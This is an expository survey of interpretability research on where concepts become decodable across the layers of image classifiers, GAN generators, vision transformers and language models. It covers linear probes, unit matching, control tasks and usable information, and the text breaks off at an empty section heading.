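# At what depth concepts can be read in image classifiers, GANs, diffusion models and transformers

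## Layers, concepts and the ways to locate one in the other

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A unit is a single neuron or, in an image network, a single filter. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is right often enough, but it doesn't specify what the activations in between should represent.

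Researchers can often predict from the activations of a suitable layer whether a photograph contains a tree, or whether a film review is favourable. A concept is a property of this kind, which a person can name and label in an input or an output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) defines human concepts broadly, as those that at least one person uses and can communicate about.

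The same concept can be easy to predict from one layer and hard to predict from another, and researchers disagree about which layers are best. Some hold that concepts are clearest near the output, others that they are clearest in the middle of the network, and others that they have no single layer. The answer matters in practice because a monitor that reads activations, or an edit that changes them, must be applied at a particular depth. Networks differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the network, with 0 at the input and 1 at the output.

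### Four kinds of network

A classifier turns pixels into a label. VGG-16 is a much-studied example. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a version that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort". The network has 13 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image, and three more layers that combine the results. The image enters at 224 by 224 pixels. By the last convolutional layers, the grid has shrunk to 14 by 14 positions, with 512 units at each.

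The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) works in the opposite direction from a classifier, turning random numbers into pixels. It is trained against a second network that learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. The Progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues tested starts from 512 random numbers and passes them through 15 convolutional layers, from a grid of 4 by 4 positions up to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A generator unit that is active where a lampshade will appear is part of the computation that draws the lampshade, and cannot be detecting it because there is no picture yet.

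A diffusion model turns a noisy image into a cleaner one. During training, engineers mix random noise into real images, and the network learns to estimate the original image. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the same network many times, each time at a lower noise level. The network's input and output are therefore both image-like, and every layer produces new activations at each noise level.

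A language model uses a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token. Models that predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones are called autoregressive. Most of them are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. An early layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer, with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, on transcripts of random legal games of the board game Othello, with one token per square. Training minimised the average of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), the penalty for giving the actual next move a low probability. Large language models minimise the same quantity on text.

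### Probes, unit matching and intervention

The most common instrument for locating a concept is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put forward as a general tool. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it and records the activations h_k of layer k. A linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from those activations alone:

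f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

Here W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training the probe does not change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, meaning that any local optimum is also a global one, so a poor score is unlikely to come from bad luck in training. Training one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

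Probe results can be hard to compare fairly when layers differ in size. The early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce up to a few million numbers per image, and a probe with that many inputs can fit almost anything. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, drawn from 4,000 in some places and 426,320 in others. They conceded that they had found no simple fair solution.

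A probe's score also needs a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, lists the usual ones: always guessing the most frequent label, probing a simpler representation, or probing the same network with random weights. A concept is decodable at a layer when a stated kind of probe predicts it from that layer's activations well above a stated baseline, and claims about depth mean little unless both the probe and the baseline are specified.

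Unit matching looks for a concept in one unit at a time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the standard procedure for images. They marked the positions where a unit's activation was exceptionally high, took the region that human annotators had outlined as, say, "tree", and measured how far the two coincided. The score is the intersection over union:

IoU(u, c) = (area where unit u is active and concept c is present) / (area where unit u is active or concept c is present)

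Both areas are totals over a whole set of images. In the 2020 version, a unit counts as active where its value is in its top 1%. A segmentation program outlines 1,825 concepts, and each unit takes the label of the concept it matches best. Both versions count a match when the score exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each lies inside the other. Freiesleben considers the evidence for single-unit concepts very weak, partly because the supposed detectors often coincide only loosely with their concepts. Some of the looseness comes from the formula, however. A unit that is active on 1% of all positions cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 10% of them, even if all its activity falls inside the concept. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 scored only 0.09 for "airplane", yet a threshold on its activation separated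 airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a separate set of photographs.

Unit matching and linear probes can give different results for the same layer. In 2017 Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation destroyed no information, and a linear probe would have scored exactly as before, because its weights could be adjusted to undo the rotation. A layer with few matching units may therefore still contain concepts that a weighted sum of its units can recover.

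Both methods only observe the network. In an intervention, a researcher changes activations or weights at a chosen place, runs the rest of the network, and measures the effect on the output. In a classifier, the researcher can force a unit to zero and count the new mistakes. In a generator, the researcher can also force units on. Bau and colleagues added doors to pictures of churches by activating 20 units that matched doors, although the same change at a position in the sky almost never produced a door.

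### Four meanings of "where"

"Where is the concept?" can mean at least four things, and the answers may differ within one network.

The depth of a concept can mean its onset depth, the first relative depth at which the concept is decodable to a set standard, such as 90% accuracy, so the result depends on the standard. A related notion is the "belief point" in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the stage at which a probe's score for a concept consolidates. The four concepts tested in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, had clearly different belief points. The score does not always rise steadily with depth. For "reasoning", it fell below its starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15.

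The depth of a concept can also mean its peak, the layer where a probe decodes it best. The peak may be far from the onset, and decodability may drop sharply after it. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports that word beginnings in speech were most decodable at layer 11, with a macro-F1 score of 0.76 against a baseline of 0.47. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes. The score for identifying individual speech sounds peaked in the same region, then fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48.

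The layer with the highest probe score is a less meaningful measure of a concept's depth when many other layers score almost as well. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten transformers for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone. When they took each word in the context of a sentence, large stretches of the network stayed at 80–90% of the best score, so small fluctuations could decide which layer scored highest. They therefore also computed a centre of mass, the average relative depth of all layers, each weighted by how far its score exceeds that of the worst layer. The centre of mass moves less when two neighbouring layers swap ranks, but if scores peak at two separate depths, it can fall between them, where scores are lower.

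A third meaning is the set of layers that compute the concept from other information. A probe curve is poor evidence of where this happens, because the residual stream carries a result far beyond the layer that produced it, and the probe itself performs a small computation on its input.

Finally, a concept can be located where the network uses it to produce its output, which researchers test by removing or altering the concept and observing what changes. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model in which a conversation partner's expertise was most decodable at layer 8 but began to affect the output only near layer 36. Freiesleben defines representation partly by use: a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and manipulating that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Probes and unit matching can establish at most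 the first condition.

### Why decodability can rise with depth

A layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot add information about the input. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes on image classifiers became more accurate closer to the output. Even in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights.

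They explain this by distinguishing how much information data holds from how convenient it is to use. They printed the raw bytes of an image file beside the picture of a lion that the file encodes. The bytes hold at least as much information as the picture, but a person would recognize the lion only from the picture.

A very small network shows the effect. Let x1 and x2 be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the concept be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and the concept is 1 at two opposite corners. No straight line separates those two corners from the others. The best line classifies three of the four correctly, so a linear probe on (x1, x2) can reach at most 75% accuracy.

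Suppose the next layer keeps both bits and adds one unit, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This h is 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or now equals x1 + x2 − 2h, a weighted sum, so a linear probe scores 100%.

Suppose the last layer then keeps only h. If h is 1, the concept is 0. If h is 0, three inputs remain possible, and the concept is 1 for two of them. The best guess is right with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 2/3), which is 75% again.

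The amount of information about the concept changes differently across the layers. The two input bits determine the concept, so the input holds 1 bit of information about it, as does the middle layer. The last layer holds about 0.31 bits, because 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain in three cases out of four, an average of 0.69 bits.

| Layer | Activations | Best linear accuracy | Information about the concept |
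|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x1, x2 | 75% | 1 bit |
| Middle | x1, x2, h | 100% | 1 bit |
| Last | h | 75% | 0.31 bit |

The two scores of 75% have different causes. A more flexible probe would reach 100% at the input, but no probe could exceed 75% at the last layer. Onset and peak both fall at the middle layer, but the probe computes the sum that yields the exclusive-or. The network's output depends only on whether both bits are 1, so the network does not use the exclusive-or.

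Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the distinction into a definition. They fix a family V of permitted predictors. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

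If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, which processing can never increase. Processing can increase usable information when V is narrower. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it adds a great deal of usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Choosing a kind of probe means choosing V. With logistic regression, the usual linear probe for a two-way concept, the usable information in the example is 0 bits at the input, 1 in the middle and 0.31 at the end. It is 0 at the input because predicting 50% every time gives the lowest log loss there, so a probe fitted in the ordinary way would miss even the line that reaches 75% accuracy.

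Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard decoder-only transformer, the type behind most chatbots, almost surely gives different prompts different activations, at random initialisation and after training by gradient descent. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. Rounding can in principle give two prompts the same activations, but billions of comparisons on six language models found no such case. The activations of any layer, taken over all positions, therefore identify the whole prompt. When a concept in the prompt becomes harder for a probe to decode in layers nearer the output of such a model, the information is still there in a form that the probe cannot use.

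### How a probe can mislead

A probe has its own weights, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than how the activations are organised. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it for all occurrences of that word. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

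They applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, and to an untrained version of it. They compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
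| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the MLP was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. Most of its success could therefore have come from memorization. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably help.

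Probes read parts of speech more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, but they are more selective on layer 2, and the gap in selectivity is larger than the gap in accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of the word is easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer rely on it. The layer where a concept is easiest to read can therefore depend on whether one subtracts accuracy on the control task.

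In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the reasoning behind the check. They argued that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a task and a probe that learns the task from it. A better probe only gives a tighter estimate of the information present, so they recommended always using the best one available. The argument is valid, but it makes the method useless for locating anything. By the same reasoning, they showed that BERT, a widely used language model, holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and they called for a formal account of ease of extraction. A deliberately weak probe roughly measures that ease.

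Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, because they test whether a probe memorises words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on a control task. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that random labels do not guarantee that all the memorising happens in the probe.

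Control tasks remain in general use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents them as the baseline. Many versions now shuffle the labels instead of assigning them word by word. Tikhomirova and Wulff did this, and it changed which layers came out best. In encoder models, which read a text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers supplied 29.66% of the best layers by raw score but only 7.41% by selectivity, the raw score minus the shuffled-label score. Some of this shift may arise because their shuffled probes scored below zero, so the subtraction raises a layer's result, and raises it most where the probe overfits most.

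A probe may also pick up a correlated cue instead of the concept itself. Most photographs of horses show a pasture, so a probe for "horse" may have learned to recognise grass, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns. Testing with shuffled labels does not reveal this, because shuffling breaks the link with both the grass and the horse, and selectivity stays high. *Probing the Probes* proposes measuring accuracy separately on hard cases, such as horses indoors.

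Another remedy is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the same cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning would lead it to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers in question still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

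## The view that concepts become clearest near the output: classifiers and image encoders

In the most familiar account of image networks, each layer builds its features from the simpler ones in the layer before it, so edges and colours come first and whole objects last. The design of a convolutional network encourages this. A filter in the first layer covers a few neighbouring pixels, which is enough to detect an edge or a patch of colour. A filter in the next layer combines the outputs of several such filters, so it covers a larger area. Only units deep in the network cover enough of the picture to contain an airplane.

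Training is a second reason to expect labels to be clearest near the output. The last layer of a classifier is itself a linear classifier, which computes the labels from the activations just before it. Training can succeed only if those activations make the labels linearly separable, which is also what a linear probe measures. This helps explain why Alain and Bengio's probes became more accurate towards the output. But this reason applies only to the labels that the network learned to predict. A scene classifier has an output for "ski resort" and none for "tree", so it takes experiments to find out whether "tree" is also clearest near the output.

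### Objects in a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues looked for unlabelled concepts in the VGG-16 scene classifier. For each convolutional layer, they counted the concepts that matched at least one unit.

| Convolutional layer | Object classes | Object parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th of 13 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| 13th of 13 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The last convolutional layer matched more object classes than any other, whereas the same method gives a peak in the middle of a GAN generator. Both layers in the table have 512 units, so layer size does not explain the jump from 28 to 51. Parts peaked two layers before objects, which would fit with the network assembling objects from their parts, although the peak layer led by only three parts.

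The network learned these concepts without being given labels for them. For example, one unit came to match airplanes, although none of the 365 scene classes is "airplane". Five of the classes concern aviation, among them "hangar" and "runway", but pictures of those scenes do not always contain an airplane.

Bau and colleagues then tested whether the network uses such units. They set chosen units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how accurately the network could still tell one scene class from all the others. Guessing scores 50% on this task. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images, and measured the results on separate images.

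For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy on the class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the other 492 units were set to zero instead, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts, though it could no longer classify much else. On average across classes, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

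These results are good evidence that the classifier relies on a small set of units near its output to identify a scene, and that many of those units match objects a person would also mention. They are weaker evidence about depth, because removing units from only one layer cannot show that units in earlier layers matter less. The counts of matching units also miss any object concept that an earlier layer spreads over several units.

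### From colours to objects in vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a token and processes the tokens much as a language model processes words. Attention lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first layer, so even an early unit can respond to a whole object. Vision transformers are therefore a fair test of whether object concepts appear in late layers only because convolutional networks use small filters.

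*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compared four vision transformers that had the same design, with 12 layers of 768 units each, but were trained differently. The first learned to predict human labels. The second, DINOv2, learned without labels, using training targets produced by the network itself. The third, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and the fourth, CLIP, learned to match images with their captions. ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, served as a comparison.

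To label the units they used CLIP-Dissect, which needs no outlined regions. The inputs are a large set of images, here 113,305, and a list of candidate words, here the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP's image and text encoders first score how well every word fits every image. The researchers then record how strongly each unit responds to each image, and give the unit the word that best fits the images to which it responds most:

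score(word, unit) = log E[p(word | the unit's top images)] − λ log p(word)

The second term lowers the score of words that fit almost any picture. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels that scored above their layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330 units per layer. They sorted these labels into categories with the help of two chatbots.

In all four transformers, colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different concepts also grew, from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. Early layers had just as many labelled units, but many of them shared a label. In the first layer of the label-trained transformer, for example, 19 units were labelled "green". ResNet50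 also shifted from colours to objects, with more units for textures in its middle layers.

The differences between the four models show the influence of training. MAE, which has to reconstruct surfaces, had the fewest distinct concepts, and almost half the labelled units in its middle layers matched textures and materials. In DINOv2, the number of concepts dipped slightly across the early layers and jumped in the last layer. Concepts for places and activities peaked in its middle layers. The visual complexity of the images its units responded to most also peaked there, whereas in the other three models it rose steadily with depth.

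Because the cut-off is each layer's own average, about the same number of units passes it in every layer, so the study does not show whether late layers have more units with a clear meaning. The labels are also imperfect. Oikarinen and Weng, who devised CLIP-Dissect, found in a user study that about 55–80% of its descriptions fitted. The shift from colours to objects is too large and consistent to be caused by labelling errors, and Dorszewski and colleagues report that it remains with a fixed cut-off.

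Further training on narrower tasks changed the late layers of three of the transformers, and the changes depended on the task. After training on eight types of blood cell, the models had more units for colours and textures and fewer for objects, organisms and activities. The number of different concepts in late layers generally fell. Training on 200 species of birds moved many of CLIP's late units towards animals and plants but left DINOv2 almost unchanged, even though DINOv2 then classified the birds better, at 87% against 80%. DINOv2's late layers apparently already contained what the task required.

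### A property that fades and returns

If late layers mostly represent what a network's training rewards, other properties, such as position in the image, may become harder to read there. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied position in systems that join an image encoder to a language model. At every layer, they trained linear classifiers to predict each image token's row and column. The encoders had learned contrastively, through training that pulled the outputs for an image and its own caption together and pushed those for mismatched pairs apart.

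Position was decodable from the early layers of both encoders tested but was largely gone by the last layer. It was still hard to read at the start of the language model. Its decodability then rose quickly, peaking at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 of 40 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B.

A layer cannot restore information that its input has lost, so the language model must have another source, which is the order of the tokens as they arrive row by row. The four corners of the image remained easy to identify at the point where the two networks join, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that the language model uses them to determine where each row ends. When they shuffled all the image tokens on their way into the language model of LLaVA-7B, its success at giving the coordinates of an object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while its success at naming objects rose slightly, from 58.1% to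 62.4%.

The first half of this result fits the late view, which holds that simple properties, such as position and colour, give way to abstract ones. The second half is harder to reconcile with that view, because position is easy to read in two stretches of the joined system, and neither is near an output.

### Perception Encoder

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, challenges this view more directly. The team trained a contrastive encoder with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters, which set records at classifying images without task-specific training. They then froze its weights and tested each layer on other tasks, and the last layer was seldom the best. They repeated the test on other encoders. The table gives the relative depth of the best layer for three tasks: tracking an object through a video, labelling each pixel by the kind of thing it belongs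 to (segmentation), and estimating distances from the camera.

| Encoder | Training | Tracking | Segmentation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2-3B | captioning | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| SigLIP2-g | contrastive, captioning and spatial | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2-g | self-supervised | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Perception Encoder | contrastive | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Perception Encoder after spatial tuning | contrastive, then spatial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

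Using the last layer can lower performance considerably. The Perception Encoder's tracking score fell from 56.8 at layer 32 to 42.8 at layer 50, and AIMv2's fell from 54.7 to 29.3. The Perception Encoder's segmentation score fell only about three points, from 41.5 to 38.6. Of the three tasks, segmentation comes closest to reading a concept such as "tree", and its best layer was at a relative depth of at least 0.79 in all nine encoders that Bolya and colleagues compared. The view that concepts become clearest near the output is therefore nearly right for object categories even in these encoders, but it does not hold for geometry.

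The tracking peak comes just before a change in the encoder's attention. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mostly to its neighbours. At layer 33, every other patch abruptly starts attending to a few patches in the background, and from there on the network works on a summary of the whole image. Bolya and colleagues describe the last 18 layers as a decoder for this global information. Their tracking test matches patches between video frames and has no trained component that could use the summary, so its performance falls once the summary begins.

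Using the last layer lowers performance least on tasks close to the encoder's original training. When the researchers tuned the encoder to supply a language model with images, connecting it at layer 47 gave an average score of 78.1, against 75.9 at layer 50, the last layer. Most of the gap came from reading documents and charts, where the score was 65.9 at layer 47 and 56.6 at layer 50. Writing captions, which resembles the encoder's original training, went slightly better from the last layer.

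Further training can also move the best layer. After full tuning with a language model, the new encoder's last layer was the best in every category of language task, including finding the object that a phrase describes, a task absent from the tuning data. For spatial tasks, the researchers trained the last layer to reproduce the encoder's own activations at layer 41, and added a second target taken from a model that outlines objects. Tracking then peaked at the last layer, with a score of 61.5. These results support a modified late view, in which the layers near the output are best for whatever the network was last trained to do.

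### Late layers and unfamiliar images

Categories that a network did not learn in training are a harder test of the late view than the training labels. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They found that the first layers, the extractor, make the classes linearly separable, while the remaining layers, the tunnel, compress the activations and add little accuracy. They placed the start of the tunnel where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, this was layer 7 of 19 in VGG-19 and layer 20 of 34 in ResNet-34.

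Inside the tunnel, images of the same class draw together and the classes move apart. The activations come to vary appreciably in only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. Differences that do not help separate the classes therefore shrink, including some that another task might need. Masarczyk and colleagues froze the networks and trained probes on ten classes from a different dataset. The probes' accuracy fell within the tunnel, and the best layer was usually the last one before it. Adding layers to a simple network only lengthened its tunnel, and training on fewer classes also made the tunnel longer.

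The main reply is that the effect belongs to small datasets. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks under varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured the share of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets that survives to the end of the network:

r = 100 × (probe accuracy at the layer before the output) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

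In 39 of the 64 networks, r averaged below 80%, which counted as a strong tunnel. Only four had practically no tunnel. The strength of the tunnel depended heavily on the training data. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images weakened it, raising the average r from 64% to 78%. Spreading the same 10,000 images over more classes also weakened it greatly, while adding more images per class had little effect. With larger images, the tunnel in one 17-layer network began at layer 13 instead of layer 9.

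Harun and colleagues then examined eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. The researchers revised the hypothesis to say that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and, with enough diversity, takes up the whole network. This counts against the claim that the last layers of every large classifier are wasted, but it doesn't show what happens with a different kind of image.

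In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) studied changes in the data such as added noise or a shift in the relation between an image's features and its label. They trained probes on examples from the changed data and compared the best earlier layer with the one just before the output. In ResNets, the earlier layer did better by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. In vision transformers, the differences were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. The last layers thus seem to lose much less information in transformers than in ResNets, although the publicly available models used in the study differed in more than their architecture.

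Differences between the training data and the test data could explain most of these results. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate this effect by probing every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets, both after its original training on ImageNet-21k and after further training on each dataset. The original model's late layers did worse the more a dataset differed from ImageNet, but after further training the last layers were the best. The paper attributes the late layers' decline to the shift in data. But the comparison changes two things at once, because further training makes the images familiar and also turns the probed concepts into the network's own labels, which a classifier has to make linearly separable at the end.

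The largest test so far, and the most favourable to late layers, is *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues fitted nearly 90,000 probes to 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets, both inside each layer and at its output. A transformer layer has an attention step and a feedforward step. The feedforward step widens each token's vector, applies a non-linear function, and narrows the result before adding it to the residual stream. Over the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best place to probe was most often in the final layer. The wide activations just after the non-linear function were best in 64.8% of cases, but the residual stream at the end of a layer, where researchers normally probe, was best in only 5.9%.

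The higher accuracy does not seem to come only from the wider vector giving the probe more weights. In the earlier of the two papers, Odonnat and colleagues tested images with speckle noise and got 59.8% from the best residual-stream layer and 59.9% from the widened vector before the non-linear function. Just after that function, at the same width, they got 63.4%. The function had made some information linearly readable that was not before, as the extra unit did for the exclusive-or.

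The choice of where to probe matters more for some images than for others. In DINOv2 with 307 million parameters, probing the best place instead of the last layer's residual stream raised accuracy by 0.1 points from 99.6% on photographs of flowers, and by 8.4 points from 59.6% on Quickdraw, a set of rough sketches. Odonnat and colleagues also trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with increasing blur, noise or snow. The best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe.

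The gains from probing elsewhere were smaller in models trained on more data. On average, moving the probe from the last layer's residual stream to the best place removed 15.7% of the errors for the label-trained transformers and 7.6% for DINOv3, which had the most extensive training. The model families also differ in training objective and data quality, so the trend does not prove that more data keeps the last layers useful, but it fits the finding of Harun and colleagues that diverse training data shortens the tunnel. For a probe on a well-trained vision transformer, the last layer is a reasonable first choice when the images resemble the training data, and earlier layers are more worth testing the more the images differ from it.

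## The view that concepts are clearest in the middle: GAN generators

A person can't identify a concept from a single random number that enters a GAN generator or a single pixel that leaves it. Supporters of the middle view expect concepts to be clearest in the layers between. On their account, a network that must produce raw data first builds up what the picture will contain, such as a sofa against the left wall, then uses its last layers to render it as textures, edges and colours. Concepts would then be clearest near the output only in networks whose output is abstract, such as a label.

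Layers cannot add information, so every layer of the generator holds at least as much about the picture's content as the finished picture does. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore assumed that a layer contains the information about an object and asked how the layer encodes it.

The oldest evidence for this view comes from GANs. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano, 2026) describes diffusion and flow-based models as the current state of the art in image synthesis, so the GAN results are now mostly of historical interest. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 have re-examined GANs using other measurements.

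### Objects a third of the way through

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied unit matching to every layer of a Progressive GAN that generates images of kitchens. They used the same thresholds as for the VGG-16 classifier, but compared the units with objects in the generated images. Matches with objects peaked at layer 5 of 15 and were rare in the earliest and latest layers, whereas in the classifier they peaked at the last convolutional layer. In layer 5, 19 units matched whole objects, such as ovens and chairs, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched colours and one matched a material. The peak is at a relative depth of 0.33, about a third of the way through the generator rather than at its midpoint.

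The shape of the network exaggerates this peak. The first layers have 512 units each, but their grid has only 4 by 4 positions, each covering 64 by 64 pixels of the final picture. A unit on such a coarse grid can't trace the outline of a stool, so it will score badly even if it helps to produce one. Towards the output the grid becomes fine enough, but the number of units falls to 32 at layer 14.

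The kinds of concept that units match are better evidence than the number of units that match. In a Progressive GAN for living rooms, with 14 layers before the output, Bau and colleagues found that no units in the first layer matched objects, except two that tended to be active at the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. Having fewer units in a layer would not by itself cause that change.

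A fixed 1% threshold caps the scores of large concepts. The 2018 study also avoided this cap by choosing, for each unit and concept, the threshold that made the unit most informative about the concept. One unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator reached an intersection over union of 0.34 with tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. To check the labels, the researchers had people describe the 512 units of one layer in their own words. At least half of the descriptions agreed for 201 units. The automatic method gave 154 of those 201 units a confident label, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them.

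Even a unit that matches a concept well rarely accounts for everything a generator does to produce that concept. In the kitchen generator, a threshold on one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window, but many windows appeared when that unit was inactive. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas.

Linear probes can pick up concepts that are spread over many units. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a probe to name the object class at every pixel of the finished picture:

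S = Σ_i up(T_i x_i)

Here x_i is the activations of layer i, T_i is that layer's matrix of probe weights, and "up" enlarges the result to the size of the picture. S holds a score for every class at every pixel. On faces from a Progressive GAN, the probe reached a mean intersection over union of 65.5%, compared with 66.5% for the better of two non-linear versions. The generator's activations therefore encode these classes almost linearly.

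Xu and Zheng also required each layer to predict the classes by itself. The richest layers were often near the middle in Progressive GAN and the later StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, while the outlines became more precise towards the output. This supports a middle peak with a method that doesn't depend on single units. But they judged the peak by looking at the predicted outlines and didn't report a score for each layer, so its exact position is uncertain.

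### Removing and adding objects

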